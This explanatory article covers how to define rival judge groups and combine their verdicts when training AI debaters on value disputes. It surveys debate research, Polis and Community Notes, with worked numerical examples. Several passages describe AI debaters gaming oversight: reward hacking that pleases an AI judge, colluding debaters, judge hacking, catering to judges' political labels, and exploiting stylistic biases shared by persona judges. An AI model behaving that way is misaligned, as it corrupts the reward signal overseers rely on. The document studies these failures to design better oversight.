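# How to define rival groups of judges and combine their verdicts when scoring debates across ideologies

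## What does a cross-ideology debate score have to decide?

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems. Two systems, called debaters, argue over a question, a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and the verdict becomes their training reward. A cross-ideology debate score adapts this method to disputes about values and policy, where no answer key exists. It rewards a debater for winning approval from judges in opposing political camps, whereas ordinary debate requires winning over one judge or a bare majority. Whoever designs the score has to decide what counts as an opposing camp and how to combine the camps' verdicts into one number.

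### How debate training works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate for tasks whose results a person cannot check unaided. Anyone can watch a simulated robot attempt a backflip and tell whether it worked, but a hundred-page answer about monetary policy may contain a flaw too subtle for the reader to find. The reader could perhaps still recognise the flaw once somebody pointed it out, and debate gives a second system an incentive to do so.

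In the basic game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. One model can play both sides and improve by trying to beat a copy of itself, much as programs have learned Go. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggested training another model to predict the human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. After training, the system can answer questions without debating, and the hope is that it has learned to give answers that would hold up if a debater challenged them.

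"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this line of argument, not every consideration that bears on the choice. The two opponents picked it, each with reason to find the strongest reply, and it ends in a claim small enough for her to assess.

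### Opposed rewards and a competent judge

The case for debate rests on the empirical claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. That claim is useful only if the opponent wants to refute the lie and the judge can tell when the refutation has succeeded.

Opposed rewards give each debater a reason to point out the other's errors. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both behave honestly, but thought this would make matters worse. Nobody has a prior definition of honesty to score against, so the two could collude on statements that sound consistent and are all false. A forum post, *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, gives a smaller example. A debater notices a fatal flaw in its opponent's proposal, but the flaw is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% and carry a 10% chance of confusing the judge. If a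 confused judge means a draw, the debater speaks up. If the designers penalise both sides for an inconclusive debate, the debater does better by staying silent, and the judge never hears about the flaw.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It compared debate with a format in which two models work through their disagreements step by step towards a consensus. The collaborative format did better than debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge model, but worse by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger judges. So conflict may be the wrong thing to show a weak judge. Collusion is a separate matter, because it concerns what debaters learn to do when they are rewarded for it.

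The judge's competence is less certain. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on debates about scientific and technological discoveries. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before debate to 57.6% after it, but the weaker AI judges showed no such correction. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that rhetorical tricks moved human verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

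Irving and colleagues worried most about belief bias, the habit of grading an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. One remedy they suggested was a majority vote among several randomly chosen judges. This is sensible if the judges err in different directions, because their mistakes then tend to cancel. But judges from the same political camp lean the same way, so the result of a majority vote mostly depends on which camp has more judges.

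### What goes missing without an answer key

The experimenters could calculate every accuracy figure above only because they knew the right answers. The original experiment also had known answers. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit and revealed six of its pixels to an image classifier acting as judge. The classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% on randomly chosen pixels to 88.9% on pixels the debaters chose. Later work that trained language models to debate also used questions with known answers, such as the reading-comprehension questions in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024).

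*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, shows most clearly how much depends on the answer key. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's verdicts train another.) The researchers trained models on mathematics problems, with a language model as judge. When they trained a single model directly on the judge's rewards, the rewards kept climbing while the model's true accuracy rose briefly and then fell, because the model was learning to please the judge. With debate, accuracy levelled off at a higher peak. The researchers could tell the two outcomes apart only because mathematics problems have known answers. Without those answers, they would have seen only the judge's rewards rising steadily in both runs.

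A debate about values has no correct answer to check the verdict against. The holiday example hid this problem because it had only one traveller, and her tastes were the standard. In a dispute over immigration levels, no one person's preferences set the standard. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) models factual debates, in which the true state of the world limits the arguments each side can make, so the side that is right will generally have more and better ones. Facts also limit some of the arguments about immigration, but they don't determine how much weight a judge should give to wages, fairness to newcomers or national continuity.

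Researchers have known about this gap from the start. Irving and colleagues noted that someone could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions, and they listed tests of value judgement as future work. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) similarly questioned whether debate's central assumption holds beyond statements that are easy to fact-check.

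Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, ran debates on 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and accepted that they could not measure the judge's accuracy. They first recorded which side each of four language models favoured. Then they described to the model a judge who leaned the other way and asked which side it would like to defend. The models tended to pick the side that suited the judge. The description was meant only for the debater, and the experimenters told the actual judge model to stay objective. Nobody trained these debaters on the verdicts, so prompting alone was enough to produce this tendency. Rewarding a debater for pleasing a panel that leans one way would presumably strengthen it.

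One response is to give the debater an audience that no single leaning can satisfy.

### Bridging and diverse approval

The vocabulary for that response comes from work on social media. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) defines bridging as increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides, which creates room for productive conflict, deliberation or cooperation. The paper states that this does not mean getting everyone to believe the same things. A system might bridge a divide just by showing people that their opponents' values are closer to their own than they thought.

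Trust and understanding are hard to measure post by post, so designers need a stand-in. The most common one is diverse approval, which counts an item as bridging when people who normally disagree approve of it. Ovadya and Thorburn define these as people who would normally disagree with the item's author. An AI debater has no camp of its own in the ordinary sense, so the workable version for debates is approval from judges who normally disagree with each other. Community Notes, the feature on X (formerly Twitter) that attaches readers' corrections to posts, uses a form of diverse approval by showing a note publicly only if raters with a range of viewpoints have found it helpful.

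These systems allocate attention, since a feed has more posts than anyone can read. A bridging-based ranking puts posts that both parties liked near the top, while an engagement-based ranking would favour posts liked by people similar to the reader. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes bridging as a way to elevate ideas that bring people together online.

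In a feed, diverse approval ranks things that people have already written, most of them with no thought of the ranking. As a training reward for debate, it shapes the debater, which produces argument after argument, keeps whatever raises the score, and will find any easy ways of raising it. Ovadya and Thorburn left two questions open that matter much more here than in a feed: what "bridging-bait" would look like, and how to stop diverse approval from favouring shallow content (their example is cat memes). They also cautioned that there is limited evidence that diverse approval is a sign of real bridging.

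The most similar method outside social media is a test for AI answers, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) calls maximum equal approval. Evaluators survey people on each side of an issue, ask whether an answer fairly represents their view, and choose the answer with the highest approval that all sides can reach at once. However, the test measures fair representation rather than persuasion, and it doesn't involve an opponent.

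Searches of preprints and the web in October 2026 found no published work that trained a debater on approval across rival groups. The closest evidence comes from debates before divided judges, crowd-sourced fact-checking, collective dialogues and elections, though each differs from debate training.

### Three choices that are easy to run together

Rewarding arguments that persuade both sides requires at least three decisions, and changing any of them can change which argument wins.

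A cross-ideology debate score has to define its rival groups, meaning sets of judges that usually disagree with each other on the kind of question under debate. A designer can ask judges what they believe and group them by their answers, as *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) did for claims about COVID-19, or can infer the divisions from how people vote. Polis, an online consultation tool, uses votes to sort participants into a handful of clusters, while Community Notes uses them to place raters along a continuum. Ovadya and Thorburn treat the choice between clusters and a continuum as an open question that depends on context.

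A designer must also decide what each judge reports. In a forced choice, she picks one of the two debaters, so one side's share of a group is one minus the other's. With separate ratings, she rates each side independently and may approve of both or neither, which gives a better picture of where agreement lies. But if each debater's reward is simply its own rating, the scoring is no longer zero-sum, and two debaters who charm the judges and ignore each other's flaws can both do well. A fairly easy fix is to reward each debater with its own rating minus its opponent's, so that the two rewards again sum to zero. This adapts a suggestion from Irving and colleagues, who let the judge give Alice any score *a* between −1 and 1 and give Bob −*a*, in order to discourage desperate gambles by a debater who is losing. The designer must also choose whether to ask for the judge's position only after the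 debate or before it as well.

The reports then have to be combined into a single reward. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists methods including population weighting, equal weighting, consensus and max-min welfare (which maximizes the welfare of the worst-off group), and notes that they encode different normative priorities. On a question with no answer key, these methods can't be compared by accuracy. Simply pooling the votes is also a choice of method, because it amounts to population weighting where the population is whoever happened to judge.

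### A running example

A small example, with numbers invented for illustration, makes the last point concrete. Two groups of judges, Left and Right, give separate ratings. A debater can make one of three arguments for its side, P, Q or R. The approval share is the fraction of a group's judges who endorse an argument, and raw approval is the fraction of the whole panel who do, with no attention to groups. (The opponent's score is left out. If it stays fixed, subtracting it doesn't affect which of the three is best.)

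| Argument | Left approval share | Right approval share | Raw approval, 80 Left and 20 Right | Raw approval, 20 Left and 80 Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Q | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| R | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.47 |

P wins approval from 90% of Left judges but only 20% of Right judges. Q wins about half of each group. R does well on the Left and wins a sizeable minority of the Right. On the panel of 80 Left and 20 Right judges, P's raw approval is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.76, ahead of R at 0.68 and Q at 0.52. On a panel of 20 Left and 80 Right judges, Q comes first and P last, although approval within each group is unchanged.

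If λ is the Left's share of the panel, an argument's raw approval is λ times the share of Left judges who approve of it plus (1 − λ) times the share of Right judges who do. P wins when the Left makes up more than about 57% of the panel, Q wins when it makes up less than about 30%, and R wins in between. A designer who recruits whichever judges are easiest to find therefore unintentionally chooses which argument counts as "most persuasive".

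When a debater is trained on raw approval, the panel's make-up determines how much each side's approval counts. With 80 Left judges and 20 Right, a one-point rise in Left approval adds as much to the reward as a four-point rise in Right approval. Rewriting an argument so that it gains one point on the Left and loses three on the Right still raises the reward, so training would favour that rewrite.

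## Should judges be grouped by what they say about themselves?

Under raw approval, each political camp's influence depends on how many of its members are recruited as judges. A designer can prevent this by sorting the judges into groups and giving each group a fixed weight, so that twenty Right judges can count for as much as eighty Left ones. The easiest way to sort people is to ask them their ideology, their party, or what they already believe about the issue under debate. If the judges are language models, the designer can give each one a persona, which is a written description of the kind of person it should be.

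All of these methods sort the judges before they read any arguments, so the groups are easy to explain and easy for outsiders to check. But the groups may not match the disagreement the debate is about.

### Ideology and party

Surveys usually measure ideology with a self-placement scale. In the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, respondents place themselves on a seven-point scale from "extremely liberal" to "extremely conservative" or say they haven't thought much about it. A designer could label judges on the liberal side of the midpoint Left and those on the conservative side Right.

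People's political labels often don't match their policy views. In *Ideology in America* (2012), Ellis and Stimson distinguish symbolic ideology, the label a person chooses, from operational ideology, the policies they support. They found that more Americans call themselves conservative than liberal, although the public leans liberal on many specific policy questions. Some people therefore call themselves conservative but want the government to spend more. In *Neither Liberal nor Conservative* (2017), Kinder and Kalmoe argue that most Americans have no settled ideology for a liberal-conservative scale to measure.

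In the United States, it may be better to ask judges about their party than their ideology, since Kinder and Kalmoe regard party loyalty as more widespread. But parties are coalitions, and two loyal members can disagree about immigration or trade. In a country with six parties, the designer also has to decide which ones to group together.

In the running example, the winner can change if some judges' labels don't match their views. The equal-weight mean averages the two groups' approval shares, regardless of group size. With accurate labels, R comes first at 0.575, ahead of P at 0.55 and Q at 0.51. Now suppose that one in five self-described Right judges reacts to arguments exactly as a Left judge would. P's approval among self-described Right judges rises from 0.20 to 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.34. R's rises from 0.40 to 0.47, and Q's hardly changes. P, the most one-sided of the three arguments,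 now comes first with a mean of 0.62 against R's 0.61, even though the score was meant to discourage one-sidedness.

More generally, let *a* be the fraction of judges labeled Left who react like the Right, and *b* the fraction of judges labeled Right who react like the Left. The measured gap between the groups is (1 − *a* − *b*) times the real one. In the example, P's gap shrinks from 0.70 to 0.56. Mislabeling makes every argument look less divisive than it is, and this helps the most divisive arguments most.

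### Moderates, and judges who misreport

A two-group score has no obvious place for people who choose the middle of the scale. Kinder and Kalmoe doubt that most of them hold a considered centrist position, and think many resemble the people who decline to choose a label. If they are right, a third group called "Moderate" would give a fixed weight to people who have little in common except a lack of interest in the scale. But if the score left them out, the debater would practise only on committed partisans and have no reason to learn what persuades anybody else.

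A designer might instead ask moderates which side they lean towards and group them accordingly, but this can change the winner. Suppose moderates approve of each argument at a rate halfway between the two camps, and a designer who is short of Right judges fills half the Right group with them. P's equal-weight mean becomes 0.64 and R's 0.62, so P wins. If the designer puts the same moderates in the Left group, R wins by 0.53 to 0.46, even though every judge's opinion of each argument is unchanged.

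Judges also have a reason to lie about their group once labels affect the score. On the panel of 80 Left and 20 Right judges, weighting the two groups equally gives each Right judge as much influence as four Left ones. If just five Left judges register as Right, they make up a fifth of the new 25-member Right group. This is the same mixture as before, so P's approval among the nominal Right becomes 0.34 and P beats R.

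Paid survey participants mostly have no stake in which debater wins, so they have little reason to lie about which group they belong to. The temptation would be stronger for volunteers who knew their verdicts were training a system that many people would consult about politics. Asking for labels before explaining their purpose would help for a while. A designer could also check labels against answers to specific policy questions, which a liar would have to fake consistently, or ignore labels and infer the groups from how people vote.

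### Belief about the disputed issue

Grouping judges by their views on the particular issue is more direct, because the designer no longer has to guess those views from a general label. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested debate with judges grouped this way. The researchers screened 650 people and kept 68, half with mainstream scientific views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The debates covered 121 specific claims that experts had checked against journal articles.

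One copy of the language model GPT-4o argued that a claim was true and another that it was false, and both cited sources. Each debate had three rounds, and the judge could question either side. In a comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge heard from a single adviser who argued for the correct answer only half the time. Judges gave an answer and a confidence rating before and after each session. The researchers analysed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

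| Share of correct answers | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges |
|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 64.2% | 62.0% |
| After debate | 71.1% | 69.0% |
| Before a single adviser | 63.4% | 59.3% |
| After a single adviser | 55.9% | 64.3% |

The paper's two headline figures, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, are debate's leads over the single adviser at the end of the session. Debate itself improved both groups by about seven points. The lead is larger among mainstream judges because the single adviser made them worse. The lead among sceptics is not statistically significant.

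The single adviser did the most damage when it argued for a false answer to a judge who had started with the right one. Mainstream judges kept the right answer in 39.5% of those sessions, against 60.9% for sceptics. A group that trusts experts may be easier for an expert-sounding adviser to mislead, though we can't tell from the experiment whether trust was the reason. Either way, the two groups differed in how they responded to persuasion as well as in what they believed.

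If we read these results as approval shares, the correct side had 0.71 among mainstream judges and 0.69 among sceptics after the debate, so any sensible way of combining the groups would have rewarded the truthful debater. That is encouraging for a cross-group score, but the correct side already had 0.64 and 0.62 before the debate, and nobody had trained these debaters to win over both groups.

Those starting figures also raise a doubt about the grouping, because mainstream and sceptical judges were almost equally good at assessing specific claims before the debate. In the paper's example, someone who believes that masks work may still misjudge a claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Two groups with equal accuracy can get different claims wrong, so the figures don't show how often these judges disagreed. A designer who wants rival groups should measure disagreement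 directly, by asking judges for verdicts on the actual question before the debate.

On COVID-19, the researchers could call one set of beliefs mainstream and treat movement towards the documented answer as progress. A debate on immigration levels is a dispute about values, so the designer could only sort judges into those who want more immigration and those who want less. Grouping by issue belief gets the positions right but can put people with very different reasons in the same group. Those who want less might include a trade unionist worried about wages and a nationalist worried about cultural change, and an argument that answers one worry may not address the other.

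Grouping judges by their beliefs on the issue is also expensive. The COVID-19 study kept about one candidate in ten, partly because it required people with clear views on each side. A general ideology label can be used for hundreds of debates, while issue beliefs require a new screening question for every topic. The screening question also records each judge's starting position, which makes it tempting to reward debaters for moving judges away from it.

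### What juries add, and what confidence weighting assumes

Sorting judges into groups doesn't remove any individual judge's weaknesses. A debater can learn to exploit them, which researchers call judge hacking. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, make a theoretical case for using juries against it. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they argue that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win and that a diverse jury might reduce the danger. But if the jurors share a bias, a majority vote preserves their error, however large the jury is.

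The forum post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* similarly distinguishes systematic error from noise, which a protocol can overcome by collecting enough answers. Political leaning causes systematic error, so the argument for using a jury also supports using rival groups.

The 2026 experiments with 507 people also tested several ways of using more than one judge. The researchers sorted people by whether they held a true or a false general belief about a technology, then had them judge a more specific claim. For example, someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed is more likely to think that American policy on them was limited to exploratory research in the 1970s. The debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each wrote three short turns without knowing what the judge believed. People who heard one adviser instead of a debate did not improve, going from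 51.3% to 48.8%.

Combining several people's verdicts worked better than relying on one person, who was correct 57.6% of the time after debate. A simple majority vote was correct 43.1% of the time before debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence added just under three points to each figure, giving 45.8% and 65.3%. Debate improved accuracy by about 19 points with either method. The researchers calculated both votes by re-analysing verdicts from other conditions, not by running separate experiments.

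Discussion did little to improve accuracy. In the groups that deliberated, accuracy was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after discussion. Among people who deliberated with two language models, it went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. This is convenient for scoring debates, because separate verdicts are cheaper to collect than conversations and leave each group's opinion visible.

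Confidence weighting is harder to carry over to debates about values. It makes sense in factual debates because confident judges are more often right. In the same experiments, accuracy was 61.3% across all judgments and 74.0% across those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. The Alignment Project, which funds research on AI alignment and control, lists confidence weighting and the pooling of several people's ratings among the questions it wants studied. In describing the problem, it assumes that each AI output has a true quality that somebody could in principle know.

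On a moral or political question, high confidence may show only how strongly a person feels. Suppose a panel has equal numbers of Left and Right judges, but the Left judges report an average confidence of 80 and the Right judges 50, whatever they think of the argument. Weighting by confidence then has the same effect as making the panel 80/130, or about 62%, Left, which is above the 57% at which P overtakes R in the running example.

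A designer could fix this by weighting judges by confidence only within each group and holding the group's total weight constant, but the most convinced members would still dominate their own group. They may also benefit least from debate. In the human experiments, judges who began with low confidence improved by roughly four points more than confident ones, although the difference was not statistically significant. For value questions, it seems safer to weight everyone in a group equally and keep confidence ratings as a record of how people felt.

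### Can a language model stand in for a political group?

Because human verdicts are expensive, most of the judges used in training would probably be models. A designer might give half of them Left personas and half Right ones. For this to work, the persona judges have to disagree about the same arguments as the people they represent, and by about the same amount.

The accuracy figures are a reason to doubt that models with personas reproduce human judgments. In the COVID-19 study, models given humanlike personas judged 78.5% of claims correctly after debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 69.8% for models without personas. The researchers took this as a sign that persona judges could be useful supervisors, which is a fair conclusion if the aim is to find the right answer. But a perfect copy of a human group would also make the group's mistakes, so if the aim is to reproduce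 the group's verdicts, beating it by about eight points means that the imitation is inaccurate.

The later experiments show nearly the opposite problem. Researchers instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief. After debate, the copies given the true belief chose the correct specific answer 93.4% of the time, compared with 8.1% for those given the false one. Debate had pushed both groups further towards the belief they were told to hold. Part of this comes from the task, because the false general belief was meant to make the false specific answer more attractive. Still, averaging the two groups equally gives the correct side 0.508 and the false side 0.492, so with judges like these even an excellent argument would barely affect the reward.

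The method of instilling a belief matters too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compared several methods on small open models. The most effective one combined written instructions, a demographic persona and a direct adjustment to the model's internal activity, and produced the intended belief 79% of the time on average. Some methods that included the internal adjustment mostly changed the verdicts of judges with true beliefs, while methods without it changed the verdicts of judges with true beliefs and judges with false ones. The researchers also noted that their written instructions told judges both to keep to an assigned perspective and to revise it when given strong reasons. A model may treat this as a conflict between instructions, so a changed verdict isn't necessarily a change of mind in any sense that matters for people.

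#### Mixed and uniform panels

The same researchers put model judges into panels of three or seven. Uniform panels used only Claude Sonnet 4, while mixed panels drew judges from five models and gave them different demographic personas. In each panel, a narrow majority, such as four judges against three, held either the true or the false belief.

Voting didn't significantly improve accuracy in uniform panels of either size. Discussion helped mixed panels and slightly hurt uniform ones. With seven judges, mixed panels rose from 58.3% correct after the debate to 64.3% after discussion, while uniform panels fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Requiring a consensus did more harm, lowering the accuracy of uniform panels of three from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because panels with a correct majority switched to wrong answers.

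In the uniform panels of seven, minority judges who were right gave up the correct answer 16.5% of the time, while minority judges who were wrong adopted it only 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels the pattern reversed, with rates of 11.1% and 27.8%. So variety seems to make a correct minority less likely to go along with the rest.

The mixed panels varied the model and the persona together, so it is unknown which caused the improvement. It may have come entirely from differences in how the models reason, with the personas adding nothing. That matters here because a cheap cross-ideology panel would probably use one model with many personas. The researchers also never tested voting in mixed panels, and a debate score would normally collect separate votes. The improvement from discussion is therefore only indirect evidence that mixed panels would improve such a score.

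#### How many independent votes does a panel contain?

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much the mistakes of judges from different models overlap. Nine models from seven families classified pairs of sentences, for instance by whether one followed from the other. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.

The measurement starts with a record of each judge's errors, item by item. Kohli calculated the correlation between every pair of records and averaged the results. If there are *k* judges and their average correlation is φ, the number of effectively independent votes is

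*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

φ measures how strongly the judges' errors are correlated, from 0, where nine judges give nine independent votes, to 1, where they always err together and give only one. On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The comparable figure for human annotators was 5.8. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

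Adding more models would hardly help. With the same average correlation, fifty judges would provide about 2.5 independent votes, and a panel of any size would provide at most 2.6. Better ways of counting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voting would have achieved. The panel scored 72.0%, while its best single member scored 71.8%.

Kohli's judges had no personas, and their task had little to do with politics. Judges in the same political group are also supposed to lean the same way, so correlation within a group is much less harmful than correlation between groups. If Left and Right personas run on the same model, they may share its bias toward a confident tone or neat structure. A debater that finds such a bias gains approval from both groups, and the score will count this as bridging.

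In the running example, suppose a stylistic trick adds 0.15 to Q's approval in each persona group. Q then scores 0.67 on the Left and 0.65 on the Right, well ahead of R on the equal-weight mean. Real Left and Right readers might not care about the trick. No rule for combining the two numbers can detect the problem, because real broad agreement could produce the same numbers.

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) suggests that shared tastes of this kind are a realistic worry. The researchers collected questions that divide people, including moral dilemmas and political controversies. Where they had human answers, they mostly kept questions on which no more than about 70% of people had chosen the same side. They used five models as answerers, judges and debaters. The models were fairly neutral when answering a question directly but tended to take sides when judging,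 even though they could declare a tie. The judges paid particular attention to the quality and presentation of the reasoning, and in debates they usually kept their initial stance whichever models were arguing.

These were older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, judging without assigned political identities. Newer models may imitate people better. But a persona has to override any stance or preferences the underlying model already has, and a fluent explanation in a conservative or progressive voice is poor evidence that it has.

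A more useful test would give the same arguments to people and to the personas that represent them, then compare approval shares group by group. If the share of real Right judges who approve is 0.20 for P and 0.40 for R, the shares among Right personas should match. The comparison would have to continue during training, because agreement on ordinary arguments at the start doesn't guarantee agreement on the unusual ones a debater discovers later. The debater also has an incentive to find arguments that the personas approve of more than people would.

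### What a debater does with a known label

Grouping judges by what they say about themselves gives debaters a simple label to cater to. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, siding with the judge was not obviously a good strategy for the models that did it. Models were more persuasive when they argued for positions that matched their own earlier views, although their arguments for the opposite positions were rated higher in quality in direct comparisons. So debaters can start catering to a label before there is any sign that it helps them win.

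A cross-ideology score would usually assign the sides, so the debater couldn't switch sides, but it could still choose which reasons to give. If it were told that the panel has progressive and conservative members, it might write one paragraph about compassion and another about tradition, because it associates those reasons with the labels. A conservative judge who opposes more immigration because of rents in her town would get an appeal to national identity. If that appeal persuades enough conservatives, the debater's reward goes up even though it never answered her objection.

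Hiding the labels from debaters is an easy precaution. The experiments with 507 people hid the judges' prior beliefs in this way. This prevents a debater from tailoring an argument to a particular judge, but over thousands of debates before similar panels, the debater would still learn from the reward what each camp tends to like. A designer could also ask judges to write down their main objection and pass the objections to the debaters without the labels. The debater would then have to answer the objections themselves, such as one about rents.

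Persona judges make the problem worse, since the designer may have written nothing more than "a conservative voter from Ohio". A human judge can notice that an argument doesn't address her reason for disagreeing and reject it. A persona this brief includes no personal circumstances, such as a rent or a hometown, so the model has to make up the reasons, probably from the same stereotypes that the debater used to write the appeal.

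## Can the groups be learned from the judges' own verdicts?

A designer who doesn't trust labels can collect verdicts first and then use them to work out which judges disagree. The designer places two judges closer together the more often they agree about an argument. Judges don't have to describe their own politics, so they can't misreport them. A trade unionist and a nationalist who both want less immigration can also end up in different places if different arguments persuade them.

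Polis and Community Notes already infer divisions among people from their reactions to short texts. The evidence here therefore comes from online consultations and crowd-sourced fact-checking, not debates.

### How Polis sorts voters

In a Polis consultation, participants see short statements one at a time and agree, disagree or pass. A consultation about pets might include "Cats require less care". Participants can also submit statements for others to vote on. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), a paper by the system's developers, describes the task as mapping a high-dimensional opinion space. Each statement is one dimension, so with 100 statements a person's voting record is a point in 100-dimensional space.

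The software starts with a table of votes, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Most people vote on only some of the statements, so it estimates the missing votes. It then applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the weighted combination of statements on which participants differ most, then a second combination that captures as much of the remaining difference as possible. Each person's scores on these two combinations give her position on a flat map. The *PCA* page of the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, explains that people who tend to agree sit closer together.

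Polis uses k-means clustering to turn the map into groups. The software places a chosen number of centres, K, on the map and assigns each person to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its members, reassigns everybody, and repeats until the groups stop changing. According to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), Polis first makes 100 small clusters for display, then tries K from 2 to 5. It picks the K with the highest silhouette coefficient, which is high when people are much closer to their own group than to the nearest other group.

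For debates, the rows would be judges, the columns would be arguments, and the clusters would be the rival groups. A designer could then calculate what share of each cluster approved of each argument.

*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) criticises two of these steps. PCA isn't designed for yes-or-no data, and k-means can put a person in a group whose centre is far from her own position. The developers acknowledge in the Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* entry that there is no one "right way" to detect opinion groups.

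*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examines how much the choice of method matters, using records from 119 Polis conversations. Polis's clustering step always selects between two and five groups, so even a panel with no real division would be split into at least two. Of the 114 conversations with a reported number of groups, 85 had exactly two.

The number of groups also depends on how the calculation is run. Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, and each update starts from the previous result. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number matched in only 70 of 112 conversations. It went up in 33 and down in 9. He doesn't claim that the new numbers are better. But if a debater's reward depended on these groups, the same verdicts could produce different rewards if they arrived in a different order. A designer can avoid this by recalculating from a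 fixed starting point every time.

### How Community Notes places raters on a line

Community Notes, which began as Birdwatch, doesn't divide its raters into groups. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, wanted to avoid the extra assumptions that clustering requires, so their model gives each rater a position on a continuous line. Raters mark a note "helpful" (1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "not helpful" (0), and the model predicts each rating as

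r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

The subscript *u* stands for a rater and *n* for a note. In a debate, these would be a judge and an argument.

- r̂ᵤₙ is the predicted rating of note *n* by rater *u*. The actual rating is rᵤₙ.
- μ is a global baseline, which reflects how generous ratings are overall.
- iᵤ is the rater's intercept, which is high for people who mark most things helpful.
- iₙ is the note's intercept, or the part of its approval that viewpoint and leniency don't explain. Community Notes uses it as the note's score.
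- fᵤ and fₙ are latent factors, the positions of the rater and the note on the line. Their product is positive if both are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides.

The computer receives only the ratings and has to find all the other numbers. It chooses the values that minimise

Σ(rᵤₙ − r̂ᵤₙ)² + λ₁(μ² + Σiᵤ² + Σiₙ²) + λ₂(Σfᵤ² + Σfₙ²)

The first sum measures the prediction error across all ratings. The other terms penalise large intercepts and factors, which prevents extreme estimates based on a handful of ratings. Wojcik and colleagues set λ₁, the penalty on intercepts, at 0.15 and λ₂, the penalty on factors, at 0.03. Because the penalty on intercepts is five times as large, the model explains ratings by viewpoint as far as it can before attributing them to a note's general appeal.

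#### An axis from four judges

Suppose four judges each rate four arguments, with 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval. The numbers are invented.

| | Argument 1 | Argument 2 | Argument 3 | Argument 4 | Judge's factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Judge B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Judge C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Judge D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Argument's factor** | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | |
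| **Argument's intercept** | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | |

Leaving the penalties aside, these values reproduce every rating exactly if μ is 0.5 and the judges' intercepts are zero. For judge A and argument 1, the prediction is 0.5 + 0 + 0 + (1 × 0.5) = 1. For judge C it is 0.5 + 0 + 0 + (−1 × 0.5) = 0. Every judge likes argument 3 and none likes argument 4, so these arguments' intercepts explain their ratings and their factors are zero.

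The computer starts with small random numbers for the factors and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error. Suppose judge A's factor happens to start slightly above zero. She approved of argument 1, so moving the argument's factor above zero improves the prediction. Further adjustments then move the factor of judge B, who also approved of it, above zero and those of C and D below. The computer finds the two camps from the pattern of agreement, without any information about what the arguments said or what the judges believe.

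### What the axis does and doesn't mean

If judge A had started slightly below zero, every factor would have had the opposite sign and the predictions would have been identical. Because the sign is arbitrary, somebody has to check who is at the positive end after each new fit before interpreting a positive factor as "right-wing".

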